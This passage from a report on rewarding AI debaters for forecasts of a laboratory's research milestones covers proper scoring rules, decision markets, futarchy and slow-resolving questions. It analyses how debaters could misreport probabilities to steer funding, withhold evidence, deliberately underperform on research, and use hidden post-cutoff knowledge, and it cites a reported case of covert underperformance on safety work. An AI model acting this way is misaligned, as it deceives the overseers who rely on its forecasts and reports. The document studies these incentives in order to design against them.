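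Even two proper scores can rank the same forecasters differently. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters who put the chance of an event at 90% and 51% when the true chance is 70%. The Brier score narrowly favours the 51% forecast, while the spherical score favours the 90% forecast. A laboratory should therefore choose its score before the debate starts.

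### Paying the difference or paying the winner

A laboratory can keep the debate zero-sum by setting each debater's reward to its opponent's Brier score minus its own. In the earlier example, the translation debater averaged 0.196 and its opponent 0.225, so the translation debater would gain 0.029 and its opponent would lose 0.029.

A debater still does best by reporting honestly, because its report has no effect on its opponent's score. It can raise its expected payoff only by lowering its own expected Brier score, even if it thinks the opponent knows more. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, designed payments of this kind for groups of forecasters, comparing each forecaster's score with the average score of the others. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, proposes them for AI systems that make predictions.

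In a debate, however, this payoff also rewards a debater for making its opponent's forecasts worse. A debater could state a false number early and correct it once the opponent has moved towards it. The laboratory can prevent this by having both debaters submit their final probabilities at the same time. A debater could also withhold a relevant result, which is harder to prevent and is a good reason to have a judge who asks questions.

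Rewarding only the winner is much worse. Suppose both debaters believe a milestone has a 60% chance, and one of them says 60%. If the other also says 60%, they tie, and a coin toss gives each a 50% chance of the prize. If the other says 61% instead, it wins whenever the milestone happens, so its chance of the prize rises to 60%. Under the difference payoff, the same move would lose 0.0001 on average. The first debater can then reply with 62%, and each keeps gaining by going higher until both say 100%.

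Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, showed that forecasters who want to beat a rival should typically exaggerate their probabilities towards 0 or 1. They also worked out how a decision-maker can adjust the probabilities these forecasters report. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict college basketball games, quoted by Witkowski and colleagues, responded to the same incentive by modelling the other entries as well as the games and searching for the submission most likely to win a prize.

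The best forecaster can even be certain to lose. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a true chance of 50%. Alice says 50%, Bob says 90% and Charlie says 10%. Bob wins if the event happens, and Charlie wins if it doesn't.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, proved that asking enough questions does not solve the problem, although many people have assumed it does. A clear leader still has a reason to shift its forecasts toward its rivals'. Suppose one forecaster knows that every event has a 90% chance, and the rivals say 50% each time. If the leader honestly says 90%, it wins only if more than 70% of the events happen. If it says 70%, it needs only more than 60% of them to happen. Monroe and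 colleagues also found that two forecasters will be roughly honest if both have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's reports. Two debaters who have just spent a day arguing about their probabilities may know too much about each other's reports to meet that condition.

Witkowski and colleagues repair the contest with a lottery. With two debaters, each one's chance of winning the prize is:

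50% + ½ × (opponent's Brier score − own Brier score)

In the example above, the debater that says 61% would have a 50.4% chance of winning if the milestone happens and a 49.4% chance if it doesn't. Its overall chance is slightly below 50%, so exaggerating no longer helps. For several questions, the organisers run one lottery per question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty remains the best strategy if the questions are independent. Witkowski and colleagues also prove that no rule for naming a winner can always make honesty strictly better than every alternative without some randomness.

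A laboratory can avoid lotteries in training because it can set the reward to any number. But it may accidentally create a contest that rewards only the winner. If it trains 20 versions of a debater, tests them on a few milestones and keeps the one with the best score, it will tend to select a version that exaggerated its confidence and got lucky.

### How many questions separate two debaters

A score that rewards honest forecasts can still be very noisy. Suppose each milestone has a true chance of 60%, and one debater always says 60% while the other always says 50%. The better debater gains 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 on its opponent when a milestone happens and loses 0.36 − 0.25 = 0.11 when it doesn't. Its average gain is 0.6 × 0.09 − 0.4 × 0.11 = 0.01 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.098.

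The standard error of an average over n independent questions is the standard deviation divided by √n. The expected gain equals two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, when n is (2 × 0.098 / 0.01)², or about 384 questions. In general, if the true chance is q and the worse debater is off by d, the required number of questions is 16q(1 − q)/d².

| The worse debater says | Average gain per question | Standard deviation | Questions needed |
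|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.0025 | 0.049 | 1,536 |
| 50% | 0.01 | 0.098 | 384 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.196 | 96 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.294 | 43 |

Even these question counts are low. With 384 questions, the better debater's measured lead will fall short of two standard errors about half the time. A laboratory would need about 750 questions for an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. With 15 questions, the debater that says 50% comes out ahead 39% of the time.

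Real forecasters can be harder to separate, because each is closer to the truth on some questions. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues compared their trained model with OpenAI's o1 on 1,265 Polymarket questions. The gap was 0.011, close to the 0.01 in the example, and only just statistically significant. A gap of 0.010 between o1 and another of their models was not significant. Frongillo and colleagues prove a bound on the number of questions needed to separate any two honest forecasters when the questions are independent. For a gap of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 74,000 questions.

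All these figures assume the questions are independent, but milestones within one agenda usually aren't. The same team works on them with the same tools and computing budget. If the translation tool turns out to invent plausible descriptions, questions 1 and 2 are both likely to resolve no. In the extreme case that Witkowski and colleagues consider, every question is a copy of the first, and asking more of them reveals nothing new about who forecasts better.

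If each agenda has m milestones and any two of them have correlation ρ, the standard correction is to multiply the number of questions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten milestones per agenda and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the laboratory needs about 1,420 questions from 142 agendas instead of 384 questions. For the debater that says 30%, it needs about 160 questions from 16 agendas. Adding agendas therefore helps more than adding milestones to an agenda that already has several.

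### Using the score as a training reward

The most direct use of the score is to train the debaters on it. Several groups have trained ordinary forecasters this way, mostly on questions about news events.

Turtel and colleagues (2025) used the negative Brier score as the reward to train a small model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones. Its Brier score on new questions fell from 0.215 to 0.190 when they combined seven of its forecasts for each question. OpenAI's o1, a far larger model, scored 0.202, and the market prices scored 0.151.

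Turtel and colleagues (2026) trained a larger open model, GPT-OSS-120B, on 7,076 questions. On 965 other questions, its Brier score fell from 0.186 to 0.165, where lower is better. Forecasting the average rate of 28.5% for every question would score about 0.204. The team also trained separate copies of the model on five proper scores. The copy trained on the logarithmic score had the smallest gap between its stated probabilities and the actual rates, while the copy trained on the Brier score was best at ranking likely events above unlikely ones. These two copies differed little in overall accuracy, and the difference partly depended on the random settings of each training run.

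Waiting for events would make this kind of training very slow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, avoided the wait by generating about 52,000 questions from old news articles and letting the model read only earlier news. When they skipped the step that removed hints about the answers, training made the model worse at forecasting. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns that models may also have seen the outcomes in their original training data, and recommends testing them on questions that were still open during training. *FutureWorld* (2026) describes training on live questions as they resolve, and reports that forecasts generally improved over eight consecutive days.

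One outcome can also be used to score several forecasts for training. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model search the news and forecast the same event on different dates before it resolved, which turned 1,028 events into 3,965 training tasks. The model's Brier score, summed over all possible answers, improved from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 when it trained on one date per event. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, which is encouraging for research milestones. However, they don't add independent evidence about who forecasts better, and Ye and colleagues treat all the forecasts on one event as a single cluster when calculating margins of error.

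A proper score does not guarantee honest forecasts if the training method distorts it. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and makes the better ones more likely. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, which is harmless for the same reason as subtracting an opponent's score. But the standard version then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can distort the score.

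Suppose a model's forecasts vary by a few percentage points around 80%, and such events happen 80% of the time. When the event happens, raising the forecast by one point improves the Brier score by about 0.004. When it doesn't, the same change worsens the score by about 0.016. These effects cancel out over many questions, so training doesn't push the forecasts either way. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation makes both effects the same size, so the gains outweigh the losses because they happen four times as often. A formula from Ye and colleagues implies that training would then push the forecasts towards about 94%.

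The 2025 experiments by Turtel and colleagues fit this account. The model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts within 10 points of 0 or 100%, compared with 7.9% for the model trained without it. Ye and colleagues found that the division made the probabilities worse but barely changed how often the model's most probable answer was right, so a laboratory that tracked only the share of correct answers would miss the problem.

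None of these models argued with an opponent or forecast a laboratory's research milestones. A reward based only on forecasts would also give debaters no reason to explain themselves clearly. The laboratory could add the judge's verdict to the reward, but this could bring exaggeration back. If the judge's approval adds 0.02 to the reward for every 10 points a debater raises its probability, the total reward is highest when the debater overstates its probability by 10 points. The judge therefore has to reward good evidence without rewarding confidence, and could do so by rating the arguments before seeing the final probabilities. People still have to approve the questions and settle unclear resolutions.

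### Using the score to check the judge

A laboratory could instead reward debaters only for the judge's verdict and use the forecasts to check whether those verdicts can be trusted. After each debate, it would record which debater the judge favoured. Once the milestones resolved, it would calculate how much better that debater's Brier score was than its opponent's. If the average advantage over many debates is close to zero, the judge isn't recognising the better forecaster, and training on the verdicts may be teaching the debaters to please the judge.

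Counting how often the verdict matches the better score would be a misleading way to evaluate a judge. In the example with 15 questions, a perfect judge would always pick the debater that says 60%, but that debater has the better score only 61% of the time. A laboratory that expected close to 100% agreement would therefore reject that judge.

If the judge also gives probabilities before and after the debate, the change in the judge's Brier score measures how much the debate helped. Splitting the score into calibration and discrimination, as the Center for Open Science did for its replication contest, can also show where a judge goes wrong. In the final round of that contest, the claims that received the highest confidence replicated far less often than predicted, so it makes sense to check a judge's most confident verdicts first.

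This use requires more of the judge than an ordinary debate does, because the judge has to commit to probabilities that may later look badly wrong, and do so in enough debates to outweigh luck. Checking these probabilities against outcomes tests only the factual part of a verdict, not the judge's view of how much each milestone is worth.

### Using the score as a track record

Once a debater has a record, the judge can give its later arguments more or less weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, studied how to do this when the forecasters want as much influence as possible. Everyone starts with an equal weight. After each outcome, their rule sets:

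new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own Brier score − weighted average Brier score))

The constant η controls how quickly the weights change. On question 1 in the earlier example, the translation debater scored 0.09 and its opponent 0.36, so the average was 0.225. With η = 0.2, the translation debater's weight rises from 50% to 51.35% and its opponent's falls to 48.65%, an appropriately small change after a single question.

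A more common method multiplies each forecaster's weight by a factor based on its own score, then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 100%. Freeman and colleagues show that this can reward dishonesty. Suppose one forecaster believes an event has a 50% chance and at least two others say 0%. If the event happens, the others lose a lot of weight and the total shrinks, so each unit of weight the first forecaster keeps becomes a larger share. The first forecaster therefore gains by saying more than 50%. As with GRPO, the problem comes from dividing by something that depends on the outcome.

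One weighting rule makes honesty the best strategy for a forecaster that cares only about its weight after the current question. A second rule does the same for forecasters that plan further ahead, but the evidence that it performs nearly as well as the best forecaster comes from simulations. Neither result covers a debater that forecasts honestly on dozens of minor milestones and then uses its reputation to mislead the judge about the one decision that sets the budget.

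The judge also has to decide which part of a debater's record is relevant, since forecasting skill transfers poorly between kinds of question. Keeping a separate record for each kind would help, but each record would cover fewer questions, so luck would affect it more. A new debater would have no record, so the judge would have to assess its arguments as in any other debate. Records would also contain little about agendas that the laboratory has never funded.

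## Forecasts about an agenda that nobody funds

If the laboratory in the interpretability example funds translation tools, questions 3 and 4 become void and half of the forecasts go unscored. This gives debaters a way to cheat, because their forecasts influence which half goes unscored.

### A lie that costs nothing

This example compares one milestone from each agenda and assumes that both would be equally valuable. The translation milestone has a true chance of 50% of being reached, and the full-explanation milestone has a true chance of 10%. The judge trusts one debater, which knows both numbers, and the laboratory funds whichever agenda that debater rates higher. The score is 1 minus the Brier score, so higher is better.

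If the debater honestly reports 50% for translation and 10% for full explanation, the laboratory funds translation, and the debater's expected score is 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If it instead reports 5% for translation, the laboratory funds full explanation. The debater's 10% forecast for that agenda is right, so its expected score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The false 5% is never scored because the translation question is void when translation isn't funded. The false report raises the debater's expected score by 0.16 and lowers the laboratory's chance of success from 50% to 10%.

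The Brier score still rewards honest forecasts on any question that resolves. But even a forecaster who knows the exact chances expects a better score on a 10% event than on a 50% event. The debater therefore has an incentive to get the laboratory to choose a predictable agenda, whether that agenda is nearly certain to succeed or nearly certain to fail.

Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010 that changing the scoring formula is not enough. As Hudson explains, they considered a single forecaster and a decision-maker who always takes the option that looks best. They proved that no score that treats all outcomes alike, as the Brier score does, can guarantee both honest forecasts and the best choice.

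A score that favours success can work. For example, the laboratory could score a forecast of p as 2p − p² if the milestone happens and −p² if it doesn't. An honest debater's expected score is then the square of the true chance, which is 0.25 for translation and 0.01 for full explanation. Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a more general version in 2020, in which the expert recommends an action and receives a share of the value it produces. But the laboratory would have to decide beforehand how much each milestone is worth. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026), such a scheme can elicit only the expected value of the recommended option, so the laboratory would learn little about the agenda it turned down.

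### Two debaters with different knowledge

Setting each debater's reward to its opponent's Brier score minus its own also helps. If the laboratory chooses a more predictable agenda, both debaters' scores improve and the difference stays the same.

Suppose the opponent honestly forecasts 50% for translation and 10% for full explanation, and the laboratory averages the two debaters' forecasts. A dishonest debater that says 5% for translation lowers the average only to 27.5%, so the laboratory still funds translation and the dishonest debater expects to lose about 0.20. It could get full explanation funded by also raising its forecast for that agenda to 60%, but then it would expect to lose 0.25.

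Hudson proves that competition of this kind leads to the best choice if both debaters know the true chances. Without that assumption, a debater can gain by getting the laboratory to choose the agenda it understands better. Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, give the example of a manager choosing between two developers. Current forecasts give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The expert is rewarded for correcting A's forecast only if the manager hires A, and so has a reason to make B look incompetent.

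The same thing can happen in a debate. The opponent says 60% for translation and 80% for full explanation, while the debater believes 70% and 80%. If the debater is honest, the laboratory funds full explanation and neither debater gains. If the debater instead says 40% for full explanation, the averages become 65% and 60%, the laboratory funds translation, and the debater expects to gain 0.01. Specialists in rival agendas will often know different things, so this temptation would be common.

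Hudson's experiments on a toy problem with eight actions and eight outcomes suggest that the method can tolerate some disagreement between forecasts. Models trained only for accuracy learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions and got worse at forecasting the others. Models trained to beat a second forecast did neither, even when random changes to the network made the two forecasts differ. Those differences were small and random, though, whereas specialists would have real gaps in their knowledge.

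### Choosing at random

In 2011, Chen and colleagues found a fix that doesn't require shared knowledge. They studied decision markets, which collect conditional forecasts for each option and use them to choose one. The decision-maker has to choose at random, giving every option some chance of being chosen, and divide each score by the probability of the option chosen.

For example, the laboratory could give the agenda with the higher forecast a 90% chance of funding and the other agenda a 10% chance. It would then multiply scores for the first by 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and scores for the second by 10. The table compares honest reports with a false report that translation has a 5% chance.

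| How the laboratory chooses and scores | Expected score for honesty | Expected score for the lie |
|---|---|---|
| Always funds the higher forecast | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Chooses at random, 90% to 10%, with ordinary scores | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Chooses at random, 90% to 10%, with weighted scores | 1.66 | 1.46 |

Random choice without the weights reduces the reward for lying but doesn't remove it. With the weights, an honest debater expects:

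0.9 × (1/0.9) × 0.75 + 0.1 × (1/0.1) × 0.91 = 0.75 + 0.91 = 1.66

The chances cancel, so the debater expects the same total score as if the laboratory funded both agendas and scored both forecasts. The debater can't gain by changing which agenda the laboratory is likely to fund. If it lies about translation, it now expects to lose (0.5 − 0.05)², or about 0.20, just as it would on an ordinary question.

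Every agenda needs some chance of being funded, however small. If the laboratory will never fund an agenda, two debaters who disagree only about that agenda would expect the same score for the same report, whatever the scoring formula, so no score could give both of them a reason to be honest. Chen and colleagues prove that this holds for decision markets in general.

### What random choice costs

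An agenda with a 5% chance of being funded has its scores multiplied by 20, and one with a 1% chance has them multiplied by 100. The largest possible payment grows without limit as the laboratory gets closer to always funding the favourite, so a fixed budget sets a minimum chance for each agenda. If the largest payment before weighting is $1,000 and the budget is $20,000, every agenda needs at least a 5% chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that moves the risk of large payments from the organiser to a third party.

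Large multipliers make the scores noisier, even for a laboratory that trains AI debaters and doesn't have to pay them. If every question resolves, the laboratory needs about 384 questions to separate a debater that correctly says 60% from one that says 50%. If each question has only a 5% chance of resolving, it needs about 7,800, of which about 390 will resolve. Capping the largest rewards would reduce the noise, but the multipliers would no longer cancel out the chances of resolving, and debaters could again gain by lying.

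In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) showed in simulations that software agents can learn from weighted scores how to combine information for a repeated decision. A laboratory chooses its main agenda perhaps once a year, so its debaters would have far fewer chances to learn.

The laboratory also has to fund the worse agenda sometimes. If full explanation has a 5% chance of being funded in the original example, the overall chance of success falls only from 50% to 48%. But in one case out of 20, a random draw commits a team to a year of work with a 10% chance of success. Chen and colleagues admit that a manager who prefers the faster developer can't credibly promise to risk hiring the slower one. If the debaters expect the laboratory's director to ignore an unwelcome draw, the first row of the table applies again.

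If the debaters have the same knowledge, Hudson's version of random choice is less demanding, because the laboratory can exclude any agenda it considers unacceptable and still get honest forecasts for the rest.

A debater may also have a reason to care which agenda wins. Chen and colleagues exclude such outside interests, but the judge's verdict could easily create one. Under the 90% to 10% rule, a debater could report just under 30% for translation and just over 30% for full explanation. This would lower its expected score by about 0.08 and raise full explanation's chance of funding from 10% to 90%. The debater would therefore gain by lying if it earned a bonus of more than 0.1 when that agenda was funded.

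### Decision markets in SCORE

DARPA's SCORE program had a similar problem with void questions, because it had 3,000 papers to assess but could pay for only about 250 replications. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team adopted decision-market payoffs because, if traders could guess which claims would be replicated, they would study those and neglect the rest.

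Under the simplest rule, every study has a 5% chance of a replication, and each payoff is 20 times larger to compensate. Prices then have no influence on which studies the replicators choose. SCORE drew its replications at random from different groups of papers. The team hoped that forecasts would later direct replications towards doubtful claims. Scaling the payoffs would then become essential, because a trader who knew a lot about one study could otherwise push its price down just to have someone check it. If doubtful studies had a 10% chance and safer ones a 2% chance, the payoffs would be 10 and 50 times larger, which would remove the advantage of doing so.

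Choosing at random works better for replications than for research agendas. Replicating a study that was probably sound costs relatively little and still provides information, and SCORE had thousands of studies to choose from.

### Forecasts that depend on the reason for funding

Even an honest conditional forecast can mislead a laboratory, because it gives the probability of a milestone in the cases where the laboratory funds the agenda, and those cases may be unusual.

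Suppose the director has seen the result of an internal test of full explanation. The debaters know about the test but not its result, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If the agenda is funded, the chance of reaching the milestone is 70% after a good result and 10% after a bad one. Given what the debaters know, the chance with funding is therefore 40%.

But the debaters expect the director to fund full explanation 90% of the time after a good result and 10% of the time after a bad one. If the director funds it, there is a 90% chance that the result was good, so the honest conditional forecast is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 10% = 64%. If translation has a 50% chance whatever the test showed, the forecasts favour full explanation, although translation is the better choice on the debaters' information. Relying on the 64% after seeing a bad result would be a serious mistake, because full explanation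 would then have only a 10% chance.

Most of the debate about this problem concerns futarchy, a proposal by Robin Hanson, whose work also inspired the replication markets. Under futarchy, people vote on goals and use conditional markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. For example, a company could run one market on its future share price if its chief executive leaves and another on the price if the executive stays, then cancel the trades in the market whose condition isn't met. Anyone with relevant knowledge could profit by trading on it, and the board could consider the difference between the two prices when deciding whether to keep the executive.

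In a conversation summarised by Open Philanthropy (2014), Hanson guessed that setting up such markets for Fortune 500 companies would cost about $1 million. These markets would make a persuasive test because the decision is clear and its consequences are visible fairly soon. The choice of a research agenda is less clear, and its consequences take longer to see.

### Dynomight's objection

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), the blogger Dynomight objected that conditional markets show which outcomes are correlated with a decision, but a decision-maker needs to know what the decision would cause. For example, traders might think that a new chief executive would help a company slightly, but they might also have heard a rumour that the board's chair hates the current one and could harm the company out of spite. Firing the executive would make the rumour more credible, so the price conditional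 on firing could be low even though firing itself would help.

Letting the market make the decision doesn't solve the problem. In Dynomight's example, coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. Contracts pay $1 for heads, but the organiser flips only the coin with the higher price and refunds trades on the other. If traders find out that B always lands heads, they will push its price up and holders will receive $1. If they find out that it always lands tails, the price will collapse and holders will get their money back. Contracts on B can therefore be worth more than contracts on A, although B is slightly less likely to land heads. Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can make traders always bid their true beliefs if the market cancels trades below a set price.

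A user of the forecasting platform Manifold ran the coin market and promised to reveal coin B's true nature a day before trading closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, the price of coin B soon rose to 90%.

### Replies to the objection

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both this market and a variant of it give badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and then somebody makes the decision. In the variant, a random daily draw either settles the market at once or reveals the coin's nature, with equal chances. Coin B's fair price is then about 74 cents if it stays the favourite until one of those things happens.

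Hanson's remedy is to let people with inside information trade and to decide immediately after the final prices. If the decision-maker isn't sure when to act, "wait" can be one of the options. The Manifold article makes a similar point, comparing the coin market to a gerrymandered electoral map.

So8res, commenting on Dynomight's essay, offers another defence. Buying B at an inflated price is safe only while somebody else's trades decide whether the organiser flips it. A trader whose own purchase would make B the favourite cannot assume that others have discovered something good about it. Dynomight accepts that a trader who knows they are last has a reason to bid honestly, but worries that everyone would then wait until the last second. Traders also have different information, so each of them still learns something new when the market chooses an option.

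A debate can follow most of Hanson's advice. The laboratory can show the debaters its internal results, collect their final probabilities simultaneously and decide immediately afterwards by a rule it has already announced. Some bias may remain if one debater has withheld evidence. Its opponent can reason that the laboratory will fund an agenda only if both forecasts are fairly high, and so raise its own forecast. A day of open argument should leave less evidence hidden.

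The weights from decision markets can also correct this bias if the laboratory uses the right chances of funding. In the example with the internal test, it would multiply scores by 1/0.9 after a good result and by 10 after a bad one. The two kinds of case would then count equally, and the best forecast would be 40%, the causal answer. But the laboratory would have to record the chance of funding that applied after the director had seen the test. If it used the overall 50% chance instead, the best forecast would still be 64%.

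Hanson's *Decision Selection Bias* suggests a cheaper form of randomness: randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise have approved. This works best when rejecting a change means carrying on as before, but if a laboratory has to choose between two new agendas, rejecting one means funding the other. The method gives good estimates of what happens without the change, but the estimates for approved changes may still be biased.

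Random schemes also cover only the people who agree to them, as a commenter points out under *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw*, a defence of conditional markets. A laboratory that commits to a random draw can't make a competitor do the same.

### Small pilots of both agendas

A laboratory could run small projects from both agendas first, so that a whole year's work doesn't depend on one random draw. Each debater could propose ten projects, each small enough for two researchers to finish in six weeks, and both debaters would forecast the results of all 20. The laboratory would run three projects from each agenda, chosen at random. These six projects would take 72 researcher-weeks, about 14% of a year's work for a team of ten.

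Because the forecasts don't affect the draw, a debater can't gain by disparaging a project. Each project has a 30% chance of being drawn, so the multiplier is only about 3.3, and it is the same for both agendas. The laboratory could also assign researchers at random. If enthusiasts chose their own projects, an agenda might do well because it attracted better people. But with random assignment, some researchers would spend six weeks on work they don't believe in.

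*0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes a small precedent. Its author opened prediction markets on randomized self-improvement experiments, then ran two of the experiments, on vitamin D₃ and on the Pomodoro method of working in timed intervals, and scored the markets on the results. The title refers to a calculation that the author calls "very bad statistical practice", and two results can't show much about whether the approach works.

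Six results are far too few to separate two debaters by skill, but they provide direct evidence about the agendas, which forecasts alone can't. Repeating the pilots every quarter would give 24 results a year. But some milestones take longer than six weeks. A team could test short descriptions on 50 neurons in a small model, but success there might not carry over to question 3, which is about a large one. Once the laboratory commits to one agenda for the year, long-term forecasts about the other are still void. The pilots only give the judge some record to consult when deciding how far to trust those forecasts.

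### When the forecaster also does the research

A debater that later works on the agenda can influence the result as well as the choice. Proper scores are higher on average for predictable events, so the debater gains by moving the chance of success closer to 0% or 100%. Under the original score, an honest forecaster averages 0.75 on a milestone with a 50% chance of success and 0.91 on one with a 10% or 90% chance. Lowering the chance is usually easier, because the debater only has to work less hard.

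Rewarding each debater with the difference between its score and its opponent's can make this worse. If the opponent forecasts 50% while the debater forecasts 10% and secretly works badly enough to make that true, the debater expects to gain (0.5 − 0.1)² = 0.16. Hudson's protection depends on both debaters knowing the true chances, but only one of them knows about a secret plan to do poor work. Models have already done weak work without saying so, though for other reasons. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that GPT-6 Astra had done this on some safety research, and associated it with the model's ethical doubts.

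Even honest forecasts can affect results. If a low forecast leads the director to assign fewer people to an agenda, the agenda becomes more likely to fail. Question 3 partly prevents this because it counts only if at least ten researchers work on full explanation throughout the year.

The simplest safeguard is to keep forecasting and research separate, as in the replication markets. For AI systems, this would mean using different models for the two jobs, since copies of one model might guess each other's forecasts and act on them. The researchers should not see the forecasts either.

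If the laboratory can't separate the jobs, it could reward the debater for success as well as accuracy. In the example, working badly lowers the chance of success by 40 percentage points and earns the debater 0.16, so a bonus of more than 0.4 for reaching the milestone would remove the incentive to work badly. But if the laboratory had funded the agenda on a 10% draw and multiplied the score by ten, the bonus would have to exceed 4. A bonus that large would give the debater a strong reason to fake success, so an independent auditor would have to check the result.

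## Scoring when the answer comes late or never

When a laboratory funds an agenda in January with milestones due in December, the debaters may wait almost a year for a score. Questions about the agenda the laboratory turned down may never resolve. Researchers have tried to produce a score sooner by replacing the missing answer with an easier question, an old result or other people's opinions.

### How long the answers take

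DARPA announced SCORE in 2019. By 2020 the Replication Markets team had finished surveys and markets on 500 claims, and Liu and colleagues noted that each replication outcome would be known only after about a year. The program's main results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, and the Center for Open Science lists the study that checked the human forecasts among the 2026 outputs. Participants in the first rounds therefore waited about six years for a published assessment of the forecasts.

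A laboratory would face both delays, because it must wait for an outcome before it can reward a debater and for many outcomes before it can tell whether the rewards work. Distinguishing a debater that correctly says 60% from one that says 50% takes about 384 independent questions, which would take more than 25 years at 15 questions a year.

Long waits also weaken the incentive to work hard on a forecast. Liu and colleagues feared that late payouts would reduce participation, and about 150 of the more than 1,500 people eligible for their project were active. Delay may explain only part of the low participation, since many people join online projects and never come back.

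In a market, traders also have to leave their money in a contract until it pays out. Suppose a trader thinks a replication has a 60% chance of success and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. If the contract pays $1 in a year, buying is worthwhile only below about 57 cents, and betting against it only above about 62 cents. If it pays in six years, those limits become 45 and 70 cents. The trader has no reason to correct a price between them, so a long-term market can be wrong by 10 or 15 points without anyone profiting from the mistake.

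A laboratory may replace an AI debater before its score arrives. The laboratory could save the debates and train the next model on them once the results are in, but that model's earlier training data may already include the results. The model would then learn to recall the results instead of forecasting them.

Some decisions may have to be made before slow forecasts resolve. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who helped devise debate as a safety method, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he means a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and people can no more stop them than an ordinary citizen could stop the US military. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives his estimate for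 the next twelve months alone.

These are one researcher's estimates, and a laboratory that thinks they are far too high still has to choose an agenda every year. But if Christiano is right, a debater would receive at most three rounds of scores on one-year milestones before the period of high risk ended, and results from a program as slow as SCORE would arrive three years too late.

### Shorter questions

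The simplest remedy is to ask about results that arrive sooner. The laboratory could ask whether raters can use short descriptions for 60% of a model's neurons by the end of March, instead of waiting until December 2027 to see whether they can do so for 95%. This assumes that the early result is evidence about the later one, or that a debater who forecasts well over three months also forecasts well over longer periods.

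Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Short-term questions get clear answers quickly, but people can dispute whether those answers matter. They recommend choosing a cluster of early indicators that are each closely related to the long-term outcome but only weakly related to one another, since an indicator that always moves with another adds little information.

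Some evidence counts against using short-term accuracy to decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the analysis, 38 questions had known outcomes. Accuracy on them had almost no correlation with people's views on long-term risks, so it did not help settle who was right about extinction. A laboratory could have the same trouble if it used quarterly scores to decide which debater to believe about an agenda's long-term value. However, 38 questions may be too few to measure each person's skill accurately.

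Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events or quantities that change slowly. Less can happen in three months than in a year, so moving a question's deadline closer can easily make its answer nearly certain too.

### Back-testing on past research

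In back-testing, a model forecasts events whose outcomes people already know. For example, a laboratory could give two debaters everything its researchers knew in January 2024, have them argue about the agendas of the time and score their forecasts the same afternoon. With enough past projects, it could collect hundreds of scores in a week. The method assumes that the debaters don't know what happened next.

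Asking a model to ignore what it knows doesn't work well. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 forecasting questions. Some had resolved before every model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data ends), and the rest had resolved after every cutoff. The models did much better on the older questions. Telling them to use only knowledge from before January 2023 closed 48% of this gap.

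Models trained to reason at length were worse at ignoring information from after the cutoff. When all the models wrote out their reasoning, the remaining gap in Brier scores was 0.097 for these models and 0.067 for the others. Yet 98.8% of their written reasoning did not mention anything after the cutoff, so a judge who read it would have had almost no sign that the models were using later information.

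Two other methods go further than an instruction. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) breaks a forecast's rationale into claims, dates each one and lets only verified claims count towards the forecast. *TEMPO* (2026) trains a model with reinforcement learning to rely on evidence from before the chosen date. Neither method removes the later knowledge from the model, so that knowledge could still influence which permitted evidence the model selects.

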